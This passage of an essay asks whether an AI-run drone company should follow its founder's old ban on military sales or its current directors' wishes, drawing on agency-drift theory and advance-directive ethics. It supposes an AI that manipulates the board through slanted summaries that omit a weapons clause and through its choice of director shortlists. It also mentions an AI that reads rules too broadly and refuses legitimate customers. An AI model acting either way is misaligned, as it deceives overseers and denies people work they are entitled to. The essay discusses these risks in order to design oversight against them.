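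These aims pull against each other, as some made-up numbers show. On a ten-point scale of how strict a regulation should be, the lawmakers in office want 3, the agency's staff would choose 5 and a rival party would choose 8. If the agency must obey whoever is in office, policy will jump to 8 should the rivals win the next election. If the agency is independent, policy will be 5 whoever wins. With $q$ for the chance that the rivals win, the expected distance from what the original lawmakers wanted is

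$$5q \ \text{ with an obedient agency} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2 \ \text{ with an independent one}$$

So the lawmakers do better with an independent agency if they think the rivals have more than a 40% chance. Gersen cites evidence that American state lawmakers behave roughly like this, using insulated boards more when their political future is less certain. Stephenson (2008) argues that moderate insulation from current leaders can serve the majority better than full political control, partly because it reduces the swings from one leader to the next.

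The founder was in the same position as the original lawmakers. To protect her ban from later boards, she would have had to let the AI refuse their orders, and an AI with that power might use it to protect its own reading of the ban. If the AI had to obey every board, the ban would last only until a board wanted to lift it.

But the example took the rivals' views and their chance of winning as given, whereas an AI that briefs the directors can change what they want. It can move a board from 3 to 8 and then obey it faithfully. Anyone who checked the AI's conduct against the board's instructions would find nothing wrong, because the board's preferences would have drifted along with the AI's.

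An AI-run company also lacks a check that most organizations have. In Shepsle's parable, an old farmer is tempted to eat the goose that lays golden eggs, but by custom he needs his eldest son's help to do anything out of the ordinary. The son will inherit the farm, so he may well refuse. In an ordinary company, directors who wanted to sell to an army would need help from engineers and sales staff, some of whom might have joined because of the ban on such sales. In an AI-run company, the directors would need only the AI's help, and the AI, unlike the son, has no inheritance to protect. A founder could restore some of this check by requiring consent from people who will have to live with the result, such as the remaining staff.

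One remedy from politics seems to work well here. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of American rulemaking, predicts that lawmakers will limit both kinds of drift by setting early deadlines, so that an agency writes its rules while the lawmakers who passed the law are still there to supervise. In 2027, the founder could likewise have asked the AI to apply her ban to fifty imaginary contracts and corrected its answers herself. Later boards and the AI would then have had less room to reinterpret the ban.

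### Patients who no longer want what they wanted

Medical ethicists have long debated whether to follow a patient's earlier instructions after she has changed. An advance directive is a person's instructions for her medical care in case she becomes unable to decide for herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a woman who prizes her intellect and doesn't want doctors to prolong her life if she develops dementia. By the time she has dementia and needs treatment to stay alive, she no longer minds what she has lost, and she enjoys gardening and music.

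In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986) argues that respect for a patient's autonomy requires doctors to follow her earlier directive. In his view, we let people make choices that are bad for them because they have a right to shape their whole lives by their own values, including how their lives end. He accepts that this is harsh. Doctors might have good reasons to give in to a patient who pleads for her life, but they would be overriding her autonomy.

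Dworkin later distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying an afternoon in the garden, from critical interests, which are interests in having what one cares about come to pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sailor who wants his wooden boat preserved. It makes sense to look after the boat for his sake even after he has died.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser took the opposite side in the same year, in *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients*. She argued that because the patient can no longer value her earlier choice, following it does her no good and may seriously harm her. People who write directives also can't foresee every illness or know what treatments will exist. Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, adds that people tend to overestimate how badly illness will affect them, and that patients with dementia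 often adapt to lives they would once have dreaded.

Parts of both arguments apply to the drone company. The founder's wish that her drones never be used to help kill people is a critical interest, which the company can still satisfy after her death. She also could not have foreseen the army's offer, just as a healthy person cannot foresee a particular illness.

The directors, however, can still decide for themselves, and Dworkin thinks that matters a great deal. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one, and who then begs for one when he is about to die. Dworkin would give it to him, even if everyone were sure that he would be appalled the next day, because he is still in charge of his own life. But if the man begged because an accident had deranged him, Dworkin thinks giving him the blood would violate his autonomy. Dresser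 favours present interests in any case, and *Surviving Interests and Living Wills* notes that she also accepts a competent person's right to put their values ahead of their present welfare. So neither side of the debate supports holding competent directors to a wish merely because they had it first.

Six years of slanted reports probably haven't made the directors incompetent by Dworkin's test, which is whether someone has the general ability to run their life by a coherent set of values. But Dworkin also says competent adults are free to make poor investments only if others don't deceive them or withhold information. If the army's contract allows it to fit weapons to the drones and the AI left this out of its summary, the directors' vote fails that condition. That still isn't a reason to fall back on the founder's ban, because someone can show the directors the clause and ask them again.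 Nobody can do this for a patient with severe dementia, so her earlier wishes have to carry much more weight.

The directors also keep their say even if they can't run the company without AI. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a patient keeps her authority as long as she still values things, even if she is too confused to act on those values by herself, and that her carers should help her do so. By the same reasoning, a director who can't follow the accounts but still cares what the company's drones do should get help acting on that concern.

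A story that Dresser retells from Parfit is closer to the founder's situation. A young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates wants to give the land to the peasants. He expects to lose his ideals, so he signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Years later he is still sane, and he asks. Parfit thinks the wife could reasonably feel that her older husband cannot release her from a promise she made to the younger one. Dresser points out that one could also ask why she should be bound to a man who no longer exists, when her present husband has so much at stake.

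An AI that upheld the founder's ban would be in the wife's position, except that it may have helped change the directors' minds. A patient's directive mostly concerns her own life, but the drone company's decision also affects people who had no say in either wish, including the soldiers the drones might save and anyone a refitted drone might kill. Deciding whose wishes have authority settles who may decide, but not whether selling to the army is right.

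### Why the choice gets harder with time

For Dworkin, an earlier decision binds only if the person actually made it with circumstances like the present ones in mind. What the person would probably have decided is, at most, evidence of what is good for them. Initial and natural baselines therefore have different standing, because a recorded ban is a decision, while an estimate of what the founder would have come to want by 2033 is someone else's guess, however good the data. Even a directive that foresaw the situation may not be enough. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, which discusses a Dutch case, says that carers must still ask how much authority such a directive should have.

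The words of the founder's ban cover drones that rescue soldiers, though she may never have thought about them and her reason for the ban may not apply. If a civilian dealer buys the drones and resells them to the army for use as weapons, her reason applies, but the wording may not cover the sale. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, study how a policy's results change when nobody updates its rules to fit new circumstances. If armies start buying most of their equipment through dealers, the ban will stop fewer and fewer military sales even if nobody lifts it. Political institutions could in principle correct such drift completely, but Callander and Krehbiel conclude that they rarely do, because self-interested legislators can gain from controlling the agenda. A director who profits from sales to dealers has a similar reason to keep the ban's wording off the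 board's agenda.

New directors raise a different problem. Three of the five joined after the founder wrote the ban and may never have agreed with it, so they may have no earlier wish of their own to restore. In the debate about dementia, some philosophers argue that a patient can change so much that she becomes a different individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock would then deny the earlier self any right to run the later one's affairs, provided the later one is still a person. The new directors are different people from the founder on any theory of identity. But they accepted the job knowing about the ban, and they are running a company on behalf of others rather than making choices about their own lives. The ban can fairly bind them as a condition of office, much as a contract would.

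The AI can also shift a board's preferences when directors are replaced. If it draws up the shortlist for each vacant seat, it can fill the board with people who favour military work without changing anyone's mind. A recommender can similarly drive away users whose behaviour is hard to predict.

If several founders had written the ban together, they might have had no single wish to preserve. Jorgensen and Shepsle, in *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project*, discuss this difficulty for legislatures, whose members' preferences may not add up to anything coherent. Suppose three founders ranked the options like this:

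| Founder | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ban all military sales | Ban weapons only | No ban |
| B | Ban weapons only | No ban | Ban all military sales |
| C | No ban | Ban all military sales | Ban weapons only |

(C thinks that a partial ban would lead to endless arguments about what counts as a weapon.) Two of the three prefer a full ban to a partial one, two prefer a partial ban to none, and two prefer no ban to a full one. Whichever option they wrote down, a majority preferred something else, so the result depended on the order in which they voted. The written ban still records a decision, but an AI could not work out what the founders "really" wanted as a group, because they had no consistent group preference.

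Somebody also has to interpret the directors' earlier wishes, and people can bend old wishes to suit present purposes. Dresser describes a 1980 Massachusetts case about Earle Spring, a 78-year-old man with dementia who needed dialysis. The court allowed his doctors to stop it because his wife and son said he would have wanted that. The court cited no clear evidence of his earlier views, and he had accepted the treatment while he was apparently still competent.

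An AI-run company may leave the interpretation of a text to the AI whose conduct the text is supposed to limit. American courts face this question when government agencies decide how far their own powers extend. Gersen gives examples of agencies denying that they had a power, contrary to the fear that they will always claim more. The Environmental Protection Agency insisted that it had no authority to regulate greenhouse gases, and the Food and Drug Administration said the same about tobacco for years before it changed its position. An AI could also read a ban too narrowly or too broadly. If it is rewarded for profit, it may decide that a dealer's order isn't a military contract. If it is overcautious, it may refuse to sell drones to a fire brigade that trains with the army, much as one model in Andon Labs' test turned away paying customers over a delivery rule.

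### Four rules for the army's offer

If the AI obeys the founder's old wish, the company turns the army down. The AI gains nothing by persuading the directors, and people who relied on the ban get what they were promised. But nobody can correct a mistake the founder made, and the wounded soldiers may not be found, even if she would have been glad to help them. This is lock-in, because one person's views bind the whole company. Founders could also abuse the rule by writing in whatever suits them, such as a permanent duty to buy parts from a relative's firm. Power then passes to whoever interprets the text.

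If the AI obeys the directors' new wish, the company signs the contract. The AI could abuse this rule by continuing to write slanted reports. A director with friends in the army could abuse it too, as could an investor who buys enough shares to replace the board. Dresser notes that in 1986 many American laws on living wills leaned towards present wishes, since patients could revoke a directive whatever their mental state. That is sensible when the old instruction would let someone die, because treatment keeps the choice open. With the drones, the new wish is the one that is hard to reverse. If the company refuses now, it can sell to the army next year, provided the army still wants to buy, but it can't recall drones it has already delivered.

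**Delay and ask again.** The board waits six months, hears from two advisers who have read the contract and the accounts without using the company's AI, and votes again. The present directors still decide, but with better information. The advisers would find the clause about weapons, and the board might offer to sign without it. Opponents of the contract could abuse the rule by drawing out the process until the army buys elsewhere. Whoever chooses the advisers could abuse it too. The AI could keep making its case during the six months, or bring proposals to the board so late that waiting seems impossible. The advisers can also correct false beliefs much more easily than they can undo a change in what the directors care about.

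**An earlier wish triggers a review.** The company keeps a dated record of the founder's wishes and her reasons. Any plan that conflicts with the record goes to outside reviewers, who examine whether her reasons still apply and how the directors came to disagree with her. After the reviewers publish their findings, the directors can approve the contract despite the founder's ban, but they must explain why.

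This rule also catches decisions that nobody would think of delaying, such as a series of small sales to a dealer who supplies the army, but only if the AI isn't the only one who decides what conflicts with the record. Gersen describes how a legislature can watch an agency by making regular inspections, like police patrols, or by letting affected groups raise the alarm when something goes wrong. The drone company could likewise let its staff, customers and the founder's trustees demand a review.

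People with the right to raise the alarm could abuse it, for instance by challenging every contract a rival wants to win. A founder could record opinions on so many matters that the board could do little without a review. Directors could treat reviews as a formality. Limiting the number of wishes a founder can record would help prevent excessive reviews, and a published explanation would at least make it embarrassing for directors to ignore the reviewers.

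Reviewing everything would be wasteful, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose, with made-up costs, that wrongly accepting the contract would do 10 units of harm, wrongly refusing it would do 4, and a review costs 1. After a review, the board still makes the wrong choice a fifth of the time. The expected cost depends on how likely it is that lifting the ban would be a mistake:

| Chance that lifting the ban is a mistake | Obey the old wish | Obey the new wish | Review, then decide |
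|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.8 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

With these costs, a review is the best choice only when the chance that the directors are mistaken is between about 20% and 42%. Below that range, the company should do as they ask, and above it, the company should keep the ban. Most decisions in a well-run company presumably fall below the range. A conflict with a wish that predates the AI is a reason to think a particular decision may not, especially when there is also evidence that the AI shifted the board.

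That is why the trigger seems the best of the four rules for the army's offer. It treats the founder's wish as a warning, and the wish can be much less reliable for that purpose than if it had to settle the decision. The case for the trigger is weaker when a decision can't wait, such as when a flooded city needs drones tonight and the only ones available belong to an army unit. The trigger also depends on finding reviewers who can understand the company without relying on its AI, and they may become scarce if most companies are run this way.
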